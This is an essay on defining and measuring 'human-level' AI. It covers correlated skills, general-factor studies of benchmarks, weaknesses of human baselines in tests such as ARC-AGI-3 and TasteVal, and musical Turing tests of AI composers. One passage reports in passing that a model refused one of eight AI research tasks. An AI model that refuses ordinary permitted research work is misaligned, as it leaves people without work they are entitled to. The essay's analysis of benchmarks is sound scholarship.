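The musical skills in the BBC and singing data are only loosely related, with correlations of about 0.3. If ten musical skills were all correlated with each other at that level, about 1 person in 27 would be above the median in all of them. So few people would meet even the standard of "better than the median person at music" if it covered every musical skill.

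### Ranking a machine that is average at everything

A machine's rank among people depends on how we combine its skills. If a machine is exactly at the median in all ten skills, and people's skills are correlated at 0.5, it beats half of all people on average score. When we compare weakest skills, it beats 10 people in 11, because only 1 in 11 has no skill below the median. When we compare strongest skills, it beats 1 in 11. On Iverson and Karr's five tests, a machine with median scores would beat 9 percent of the adults by best score and 88 percent by worst score.

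Each ranking suits a different purpose. Someone commissioning a symphony cares about the composer's strongest skill, not whether he can cook. The weakest skill may matter more in a household helper, because one who does everything else well but forgets to turn off the stove is dangerous.

Burnell and colleagues propose profiling AI systems across ten faculties. They write that a system above the median in all ten demonstrates that it can match the abilities of at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately. But if the system is only just above each median, it matches someone in every faculty only if that person is below the median in all ten, and such people could be 1 in 11 or fewer. Their claim about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten is safer. At most 1 percent of people can be above it in each faculty, so it must match at least 90 percent of people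 in all ten.

### General ability in people and in AI models

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a single general ability, which he called *g*. Psychologists now usually measure it as a total of test scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this total typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores. If ten tests were all equally correlated, that would mean a correlation of 0.33 to 0.56 between any two tests, and between 1 person in 23 and 1 in 9 would score above the median on all ten.

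The total summarizes the correlations but doesn't explain them. They could come from one underlying ability, as Spearman thought, or from many smaller abilities that overlap or help each other develop. Either way, a person's score on one test partly predicts their scores on others, which is partly why we find it natural to call one person more intelligent than another.

AI models show the same pattern, and more strongly. Krakauer treated models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, the weighted total accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Part of this is because newer models are better at almost everything. After he removed the time trend, the figure was 77 percent. Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found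 that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the figure was 65.6 percent.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024. But the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, and he calls his conclusions provisional because the samples are so small. He also reports that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general factor, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialization. This evidence is weak, because removing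 a factor that five benchmarks share equally makes the remainders nearly cancel out, which alone produces an average of about −0.25.

Even if there were a very strong general factor, we couldn't infer a model's human level in one skill from its level in another. The correlations show that models which are better at mathematics than other models also tend to be better at coding, but not how any model compares with people. Suppose every new model improved equally in mathematics and composing, but the models began near the top of the human range in mathematics and near the bottom in composing. The two skills would be perfectly correlated, but every model would be far better at mathematics than at composing by human standards. The benchmarks in these studies also cover mostly text, mathematics and code. None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests music, so the high correlations may not extend to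 music.

### "Human-level" as superhuman

If human-level AI must be at least as good as people at everything, it arrives only when its weakest skill reaches human level. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) concludes that the first machine to match people in every mental skill will in practice be much better than people at many of them, and may seem "very super-human".

Machines that match people at every skill will likely be far better than people at some of them. Chess programs have been better than every human player for decades, and a more general machine can run one of them, so it will already be far above people at chess when it matches them at the last remaining skill. The same applies to any other skill in which machines have passed the best humans, unless someone deliberately limits them. The conclusion would fail only if machines reached human level in all skills at about the same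 time, and the uneven scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 suggest that they will not.

How far such a machine would surpass people depends on which people it has to match. If it had to match the median adult in every skill, composing would delay it very little, because the median adult doesn't compose. Matching the best composer would take much longer, and the machine could keep improving at everything else in the meantime.

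AI Impacts considers a looser definition, in which a machine is "competitive with a human" because its strengths make up for its weaknesses. This requires a way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. One option is the price buyers will pay, but some companies would pay more for a microscope than for a worker, and a microscope is not human-level. AI Impacts therefore keeps the stricter definition. It also warns that events people expect from human-level AI may happen before any machine meets that definition. For example, a machine that could do AI research could greatly speed up progress even if it couldn't write a tune.

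### Whether people are general

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues that people do not have general intelligence, although many definitions treat them as the model of it. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to remember a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that the product is as advertised, because most people would fail too.

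He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People aren't general by this definition, because computers have learned to do things that nobody can, such as estimating a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina. No individual has all the skills that people have collectively, though a machine could in principle combine them. Human-level AI would then be less capable than AGI, and AGI would be the same as superintelligence.

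Yampolskiy is right to separate what one person can do from what people can do collectively, since a machine could reach the first level long before the second. His proof that people are not general depends on a much stricter definition than most researchers use, and someone who defines AGI as matching an educated adult can accept all of his examples. He also claims that his definitions settle how suddenly superintelligence would follow AGI, because under them the two are the same. That can't be right as a prediction, because renaming the stages doesn't change how many years pass between a machine that matches an educated adult and one that surpasses everyone at everything.

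*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes a similar argument, partly with Kurzweil's example. It distinguishes two kinds of generality, the wide range of things an average educated person can do and humanity's capacity to produce specialists in almost any field. It challenges the first by suggesting that we ask the average person to compose a symphony like Beethoven, and the second by pointing out that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since computers play far better. The Beethoven example shows that an average person's abilities have limits, but not that they are narrow.

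Generality can also be a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the division between narrow and general AI with six levels, starting at level 0 for no ability in any domain. They put the Go program AlphaGo at level 1 because it has mastered a single task, and Waymo's self-driving car at level 2 because driving combines related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at level 3, which covers several domains that require different abilities. Level 4 requires most human cognitive domains, and level 5 requires all of them.

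The scale is meant to show regulators how widely a system's effects could spread, and it suits that purpose. It doesn't set a standard for how well a system must do each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same level of generality as ChatGPT-3.5, although it could do many things better, a difference reflected on a separate scale for complex goals. A program that could write a dull waltz, a dull essay and a simple proof might be as general as one that did all three brilliantly. Breadth and human level are therefore separate questions, and level 4 still requires somebody to list the domains before anyone can say what "most" of them are.

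### Objections to a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of ranking all minds from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different result. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far above people at some tasks and below them at others, without ever being human-like overall.

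They conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence. People's test results support the point about mistakes. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* reports that 29 percent of children and adolescents who take five tests have at least one score in the bottom 9 percent. One such score is therefore common among young people and is weak evidence about their other abilities.

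But if one system is better than another at every task under consideration, it is ahead under any weighting that gives each task a positive weight. The weights affect which system is ahead only when each is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that this is nearly always the case when we compare machines with people, and at present it is. Their argument is weaker when we compare one model with another, because a model that scores higher on one of the usual benchmarks tends to score higher on the others.

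Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion by mathematics. He calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" and denies that it can define AGI, because people vary and there is no agreed set of tasks, method of combining abilities or limit on resources. In his framework, a claim about generality must specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. One measure of generality is then the average score,

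G = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where A is the system, B is its budget, τ is a task drawn at random from the stated mix, and Π is the score on that task. Without the mix, he argues, a claim that a system is an AGI is not false but undefined.

Suppose a system scores 1 on everything except music, where it scores 0.2. If 2 percent of the tasks are musical, its average is 0.984. If half of them are, its average is 0.6. Majumdar also considers a stricter measure, the score that the system reaches on nearly all tasks, say 95 percent of them. This measure is 1 if music makes up at most 5 percent of the mix, and 0.2 if it makes up any more. He proves more generally that very small changes in the mix of tasks can invalidate a claim to AGI. This fragility comes from strict cut-offs. A small change in the mix changes the average only slightly, so reporting the average avoids the sudden drop.

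### Stating the tasks and the weights

Majumdar's requirements also show how to make "human-level" usable. Once someone states the tasks, the weights, the conditions and the reference population, the term has a definite meaning, even if other people would have chosen differently. The decathlon, for example, combines ten events using scoring tables that officials could have drawn up differently. Other tables might sometimes produce a different winner, but nobody disputes who won because everyone knows the tables in advance.

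Hendrycks and colleagues do much the same for AGI, with ten areas worth 10 percent each. Aguilera Briones praises this approach for naming its reference population, but adds that choosing the weights and adapting human tests to machines are new decisions that need to be disclosed.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. Under them, a system with 90 percent for speed and nothing for long-term memory storage gets as many points from those two areas as another system gets from 90 percent for knowledge and nothing for speed. Reynolds considers these failures very different, because a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

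GPT-5 scored 57 percent in total, but if each area could count for anything from 5 to 15 percent, its total could range from about 44 to 71 percent depending on the weights. That range is wide enough to change a claim about how far AI has come. GPT-5 would still fall short of AGI under any of these weights, because a total of 100 percent requires full marks in every area. Reynolds's objection therefore applies to the score as a measure of progress, but not to the definition of AGI.

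The method of combining the scores can matter more than the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results using geometric as well as arithmetic means. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores in the ten areas is zero because its score for memory storage is zero. If that score rose to 1 percent, the geometric mean would be 39 percent. The geometric mean captures Reynolds's idea that some weaknesses are disabling, but it exaggerates the difference between no ability and almost none.

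The choice of tasks affects whether a machine counts as human-level. If Hendrycks and colleagues added composing to their list and required the level of the median composer, a machine would have to write music to pass, and most well-educated adults would fail too.

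## How benchmarks measure the human side of the comparison

After choosing tasks and weights, researchers still need a human baseline, and most never measure one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers that reported a human baseline and 305 that did not. Where a baseline exists, "human performance" may mean the performance of two people who tried each task, ten members of the public, or the best of a few specialists. The same model score can be above one of these baselines and below another.

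### One score against four baselines

*TasteBench* (2026) measures how well AI models can predict which of two food products a panel of tasters will rate higher. The panelists were consumers with no training in tasting, and each rated some of the products in a category. To get a human baseline, the researchers checked how often each of 627 panelists put two products in the same order as the average of everyone else on the panel. They also compared one half of the panel with the other to estimate how consistent the whole panel's ranking was, which gave a rough ceiling on how well anyone could predict it.

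The best model ordered 66.1 percent of the pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Human baseline | Score | Model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Panelist at the 25th percentile | 50% | Far above |
| Median panelist | 65.0% | Slightly above |
| Panelist at the 75th percentile | 75% | Below |
| Consistency of the whole panel | 82.5% | Far below |

A press release could truthfully say that the model beats the typical person, that it is within the normal human range, or that it falls well short of a human panel.

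A panel does better than its individual members because their quirks partly cancel out. Suppose each juror in a song contest has a 65 percent chance of picking the better of two songs, and the jurors' mistakes are independent. A majority of three jurors will be right about 72 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 85 percent. Real jurors share tastes and prejudices, so they gain less from voting. On a wider set of pairs, the food model got 68.3 percent right, about as good as two panelists combined.

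The people and the model did slightly different tasks. The model predicted the panel's verdict, while the panelists rated what they had eaten. A panelist who loved a product that everyone else disliked had made no mistake, but was still scored as wrong. This must have happened often, because agreement among the panelists was only 0.077, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the researchers had asked people to guess what others would like, the median might well have been higher, and the model's lead of 1.1 points could have disappeared.

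### Who takes the test, and how many

Researchers often measure human performance by testing whoever is easy to recruit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize baselines built from graduate students, collaborators and online crowdworkers. Such people tend to come from rich, educated, Western societies, so their average score is a poor guide to humanity's. Romero and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and scores reported without uncertainty estimates.

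Recruiting specialists gives a more demanding baseline, but even specialists miss questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues cite average scores of about 70 percent for experts in the relevant field and 85 to 88 percent for the leading models of the time. The human average would presumably have been lower if each scientist had taken the whole test, including the questions outside their field.

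The average score of a small sample can be far from the true average by chance. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about the same as the adults' scores in Kurzweil's experiment with computer verse. The average of two people will typically miss the true average by about 11 points, and the average of ten people by about 5. Researchers would need nearly 100 people to be 95 percent sure of coming within 3 points.

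If researchers use the best score instead of the average, the baseline also rises with the number of people they recruit. The best of *n* people chosen at random is, on average, at percentile 100*n*/(*n* + 1) of the population they came from. That is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 96th for 24. A program that composed better than the best of three conservatory graduates would have beaten a good graduate, but not necessarily an outstanding one.

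*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), one of the most demanding recent comparisons, tested how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. A separate AI agent wrote all the code and ran the experiments, so the person or model only had to decide what to try. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip and last up to 120 hours overall. The people tested were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

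The baseline for each task was the best human attempt. With 24 experts spread across eight tasks, that means the best of about three people. On average, it should be near the 75th percentile of experts like these, who were already a select group.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by comparing how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been less efficient than the baseline.

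The expert baseline was the best of three attempts, which partly reflects luck, while each model's result was an average over six attempts per task. This makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat than the experts' typical ability would suggest. No single expert set the baseline, because it combines the winners of eight separate contests.

### When "solvable by humans" means two people in ten

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tests models on puzzles that require no specialist knowledge, so it recruits members of the public for the human testing. Its latest benchmark consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report that introduced the benchmark, describes the human testing in unusual detail.

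The foundation brought 486 people to a testing center in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes on one game and stopped them after 30. The researchers excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. They thought these people had misunderstood the incentives, but skipping hard games is reasonable when every solved game earns the same bonus. Without these sessions, the baseline measures people who were trying to do well at each game.

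Ten people tried each game. The foundation calls a game solvable by humans if at least two of the ten completed all of its levels, and every game in the benchmark met that standard. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game that eight of the ten failed would also qualify. "Humans can solve 100 percent of the games" is therefore true of people collectively, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

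The benchmark also scores how few moves a player needs. For each level, the researchers rank the people who completed it by their number of moves and use the middle person as the baseline, or the one who used more moves if two are in the middle. If all ten people completed the level, the baseline is the sixth-best of the ten, at the 50th percentile. If five did, it is the third-best, at the 80th percentile, and if only two did, it is the second-best, at the 90th. The baseline therefore represents a more unusual degree of ability on harder levels.

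A model's score on a level is the ratio of the baseline number of moves to the model's own number, squared, up to a cap. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. A person who took 15 would score 44 percent. The people tested must have averaged below 100 percent, because nobody can score more than that for a whole game, players who take more moves than the baseline score less, and players who fail a level get nothing for it. A model that scores 80 percent could be better than many of the people tested.

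When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Time, tools and memory

Astra's overall score was 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent, depending on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions to fit in the model's memory.

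OpenAI had already argued for such a change in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long sessions. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected to the adapter because rival developers cannot use it.

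Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats all models alike, which is an advantage when ranking them against each other. The adapter seems closer to equal conditions when comparing a model with people, because the people tested in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move to the next. In the newest result, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter. ARC Prize has said that such a score doesn't prove a system is an AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

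Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from them. They concede that this is odd, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would also give people the same tools as the machine, which at least keeps the comparison even.

Of the tools a benchmark might let people use, AI is the hardest to decide about. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an automated system using the same model. The system did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it beat neither. But neither side was consistently ahead, and tasks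 that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other.

A baseline set by people working with an AI assistant shows what a person adds to the AI, which helps an employer decide whether to keep a person on the job. It can't show whether the AI is better than an unaided person, and it will rise whenever the assistant improves, even if the people stay the same. A studio could judge whether it still needs composers by comparing a music generator alone with composers who draft with one, but that comparison would be a poor way to judge whether machines compose as well as people.

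Jaffe and Sherburn made the opposite choice and did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although the experts had the same AI coder as the models. They also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review before starting. Without this preparation, the baseline would have measured how well experts do on a problem they had just encountered, and would probably have been lower.

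Small changes in the conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In a variation on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the models how their work would be scored, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. But the experts had known the scoring method and might also have done worse without it, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model compares with people under equal conditions. With only four tasks, the drop was also not statistically significant.

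### Questions chosen because people find them easy

A benchmark can also start from things almost everyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variations. Each original had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five existing models also had to get the original wrong at least once in four tries.

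*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them got right. On a single attempt, these people averaged 90.8 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8 percent on the full set of questions. So the best model seems to have beaten ordinary people on questions that the researchers chose because people find them easy and models had failed them.

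The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different questions. The researchers also removed every question that two or more of the four people missed, which raised the human score and guaranteed that it would be at least 75 percent. The average of 90.8 percent implies that on about 37 percent of the remaining questions, one of the four people answered wrong. "Easy for people" therefore means that most people get each question right, though a typical person may still miss some.

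Kelly and colleagues focused more on whether models are reliable. They gave a model credit for a family only if it answered each of the four questions correctly four times. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent by this standard, and Astra led with 92.4 percent.

There is no matching figure for people, and it can't be calculated from single-attempt scores. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row only 70 percent of the time. It did much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated in a few families of questions. The same calculation for people, starting from 90.8 percent, gives 21 percent, but their mistakes surely cluster too. A fair baseline would require asking the same people the same sort of question 16 times, and by the end their scores might reflect boredom as much as ability.

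Models do much worse on some other tests that people find easy. Humanity's Sixth Sense has 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. A human control group scored 93.1 percent, according to a Russian technology article, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). GPT-6 Astra led the 25 models with 53.6 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 percent. People average almost the same score on both exams, but the leading model beats them on the first and trails them by about 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

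### Measuring tasks in human hours

A human baseline can be a time instead of a score. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and then tests which ones a model can complete. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR summarizes each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. In 2025, METR found that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months.

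Romero and colleagues think measuring tasks in hours of human work makes comparisons between people and AI more meaningful, since an hour means the same thing on an easy test as on a hard one. But they point out that the people timed were a very specific sample. If METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every task would have taken them twice as long and every model's horizon would have doubled, without any change in what the models could do. The growth rate would stay the same, because every horizon would be multiplied by the same amount.

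The time a person takes on a task also doesn't indicate the quality of the result unless the task has a clear standard for success. One composer may need a morning to write a minute of film music and another may need a week, and the slower one may write the better piece. To measure a time horizon for composing, someone would first have to decide which pieces are good enough.

Romero and colleagues' own proposal is to rate each task by how many of the world's people could do it. Their scale is logarithmic. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the difficulty level is

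L = −log_B(p),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. If only one person in 100,000 could write a convincing fugue, that would be a level 5 task. A model's level in a skill would then show how rare its ability is among people, instead of whether it passed an "average person" or an "expert".

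Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate the shares. They take results from existing tests, such as international school exams, and give a language model a description of the test-takers. The model estimates how the world population would have done on each question, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and how much adults forget.

To check the method, they had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the errors were low with their best prompts. This is encouraging, but predicting the results of all the pupils in a study from a group of them is much easier than predicting the results of all of humanity from those of pupils, and there are no real results to check the second prediction against. The scale also can't place a rare skill accurately if the original tests didn't include it, and school exams don't test skills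 such as writing a fugue.

The proposal replaces a vague reference population with a definite one, everyone in the world. The 70 percent that science experts score on GPQA Diamond would then no longer suggest mediocre ability, because very few people could match it.

### What a good baseline costs

Testing more people would fix a small baseline, but it is expensive. An expert's attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks cost $9,123 on average, including a salary of $119 an hour. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so its 42 attempts, six at each of seven tasks, cost less than $12,000. Testing 100 experts on every task would have cost more than $7 million.

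Researchers with a budget for 24 experts could test 12 tasks with two people each, or two tasks with 12 people each. The first plan covers more kinds of work, while the second shows much more clearly how widely experts differ on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used eight tasks, which is closer to the first plan. That makes sense when results vary greatly between tasks, as theirs did, but it leaves the spread of expert ability on any one task largely unknown.

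Members of the public cost much less to test than experts. The ARC Prize Foundation could test hundreds of people at no more than $140 a session, plus bonuses, but only because its puzzles require no training. Paying experts less would not help much if the good ones declined or the rest stopped trying. Testing is therefore most expensive for the skills where people differ most in what they have learned, including composing and most professional work.

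Reporting a human baseline clearly takes much less work than adding participants to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, includes a short checklist for human baselines. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also give the scores, justify any summary measure that differs from the one used for the model, and describe what resources people had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgment or earlier models' scores.

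The last rule is a sensible way to deal with cost. A developer who can't afford 100 virologists can still say so, and readers will know not to treat a model's score as better or worse than a virologist's. Developers don't yet follow the standard closely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that the companies reported many details inconsistently and left out a few.

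Researchers could also publish every person's score, which takes almost no extra work once they have tested the people, and let readers choose the reference point. The table for TasteBench is possible only because TasteBench reports the spread of the panelists' scores as well as the median. From the median alone, a reader would learn that the model was 1.1 points better than people, but not that about a quarter of the panelists did no better than a coin toss or that another quarter scored 75 percent or more.

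## Where AI music falls within the human range

TasteBench could rank a model among people because every panelist had a score, but composers are rarely scored. According to *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025), one of the most common ways to evaluate AI music is still a musical Turing test, in which listeners guess whether a person or a machine made a piece. Such tests are much older than today's song generators, and even the early results were hard to interpret.

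### Programs that imitated Bach and Chopin

David Cope, a music professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz, began work in 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. It chopped a composer's works into fragments and reassembled them into new pieces. Hofstadter's *Sounds Like Bach* compares this to doing a jigsaw puzzle. Each fragment had to fit its neighbors and go in a part of the new piece similar to the one it came from.

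In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter dismissed the idea that a cheap machine might soon produce new Chopin or Bach as "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he played an EMI mazurka in Chopin's style and was shaken, because it sounded expressive and did not seem plagiarized. When he played EMI's imitations of Bach at his lectures, about a third of the audience usually failed to pick out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the computer's work.

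EMI's imitations fooled experts in the 1990s, but that doesn't show it had reached the top of the human range. Its success sometimes made Hofstadter wonder whether Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. A less drastic explanation is that a short piece in a familiar style contains little of what made the style's inventor great. Hofstadter points out that someone could capture many of a composer's shallower trademarks and still miss the essence. *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, an article in a music theory journal, credits EMI with sounding convincing "at first hearing", which doesn't mean its music holds up on repeated listening.

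One early test also included a living composer. The Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* describes a contest Hofstadter organized at the University of Oregon, in which the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one by the computer program EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the genuine Bach and that Larson's was the computer's, according to *Computer composes music*, a news report on the contest. So EMI beat a trained musician at sounding like Bach. One rival and one piece are too few to calculate a percentile, but most later tests show even less about how a machine ranks among people.

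Donya Quick's program Kulitta did well in a test of this kind at Yale. In two experiments, each with more than 100 people of varied musical experience, listeners rated 40 short phrases on a seven-point scale from "absolutely human" to "absolutely computer". On average, they rated Kulitta's phrases closer to human than to computer. Synthtopia's *If There Was A Turing Test For Music Artificial Intelligence* called this a low bar, since any programmer with a musical background should be able to generate usable phrases. It suggested harder tests, such as writing a top 40 hit or winning a classical composition contest.

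In a 2023 University of York study, 50 people with a high level of musical knowledge rated excerpts composed by humans higher than those composed by machines. They judged melody, harmony, rhythm and three other criteria without knowing who or what had composed each excerpt.

### Whether listeners can tell the difference

Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a written description into a finished song with vocals. In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos tested 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer (2025). Each person heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and had to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97 percent could not tell the difference.

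The pass mark was stricter than the headline suggests. Terrence O'Brien, an editor at the Verge, pointed out that listeners had to classify all three tracks correctly, so somebody who got two right counted as failing. Coin-toss guessing doesn't explain the result, because it would produce a pass 12.5 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of the listeners passed. They may have assumed that most music is made by humans. People who heard no difference but called one track in five AI would pass about 3 percent of the time.

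The survey also used only one human track. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three samples were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A recent hit or a live recording might have given a different figure.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a larger pool of music. It paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists on the website Jamendo. Each listener heard four of these pairs, then a fifth pair as an attention check: Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose lyrics say it is not human. The researchers kept 308 people who recognized the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before.

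When the two songs in a pair were chosen at random, listeners who named one as the AI song were right 53 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the songs were closely matched in style, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Matching probably helps because it removes distracting differences in style and leaves clues such as an artificial voice, which listeners often mentioned. These figures exclude the 43 percent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers are counted as wrong, listeners got only about a third of all pairs right.

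Other things being equal, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for people who had played for less than one. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4, so some of the apparent musical skill may be familiarity with how Suno sounds.

All these tests measure how well listeners can tell songs apart, so they don't give the machine a percentile among composers. Many people would also fail to tell a first-rate songwriter's work from a competent one's, and that wouldn't make the two writers equal. Researchers would have to show that the same listeners can tell better human composers from worse ones before treating a failure to tell songs apart as evidence of a machine's rank.

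The problem is worst when the human piece is by a great composer. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) compares a sample by a new composing program with one by Beethoven. Of 20 listeners with at least 11 years of music education, nine thought the Beethoven was the human piece, nine chose the machine's and two were unsure. The study concludes that even experts could not distinguish the program's music from Beethoven's, but 20 listeners are too few to support that conclusion. If experts could recognize Beethoven 65 percent of the time, a group of 18 would still do no better than an even split about one time in seven. Given EMI's success at Eastman, even a large, careful study with the same result would show good imitation, which is a different skill from Beethoven's.

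### Which songs people prefer

Preference tests come closer to measuring quality. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) used a large listening survey to compare several generators with human recordings from Jamendo, and listeners preferred Suno's songs to the human ones by a considerable margin. The people who made the human recordings had written, performed and published music, so they were far above the median adult. But they were not a sample of leading professionals, and the result doesn't show how Suno would compare with that group.

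The wording of the question also matters. *Melody or Machine* (2025) had listeners choose the "more realistic" song from each pair, then used their choices to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess. Several AI systems rated above human songs. A real song cannot be less real than a generated one, so the votes must partly reflect how polished the recordings were. The choice of songs also mattered a great deal. Udio's songs from the study's own collection rated 206 points above Udio's songs from another benchmark, so listeners would be expected to choose them about three times in four.

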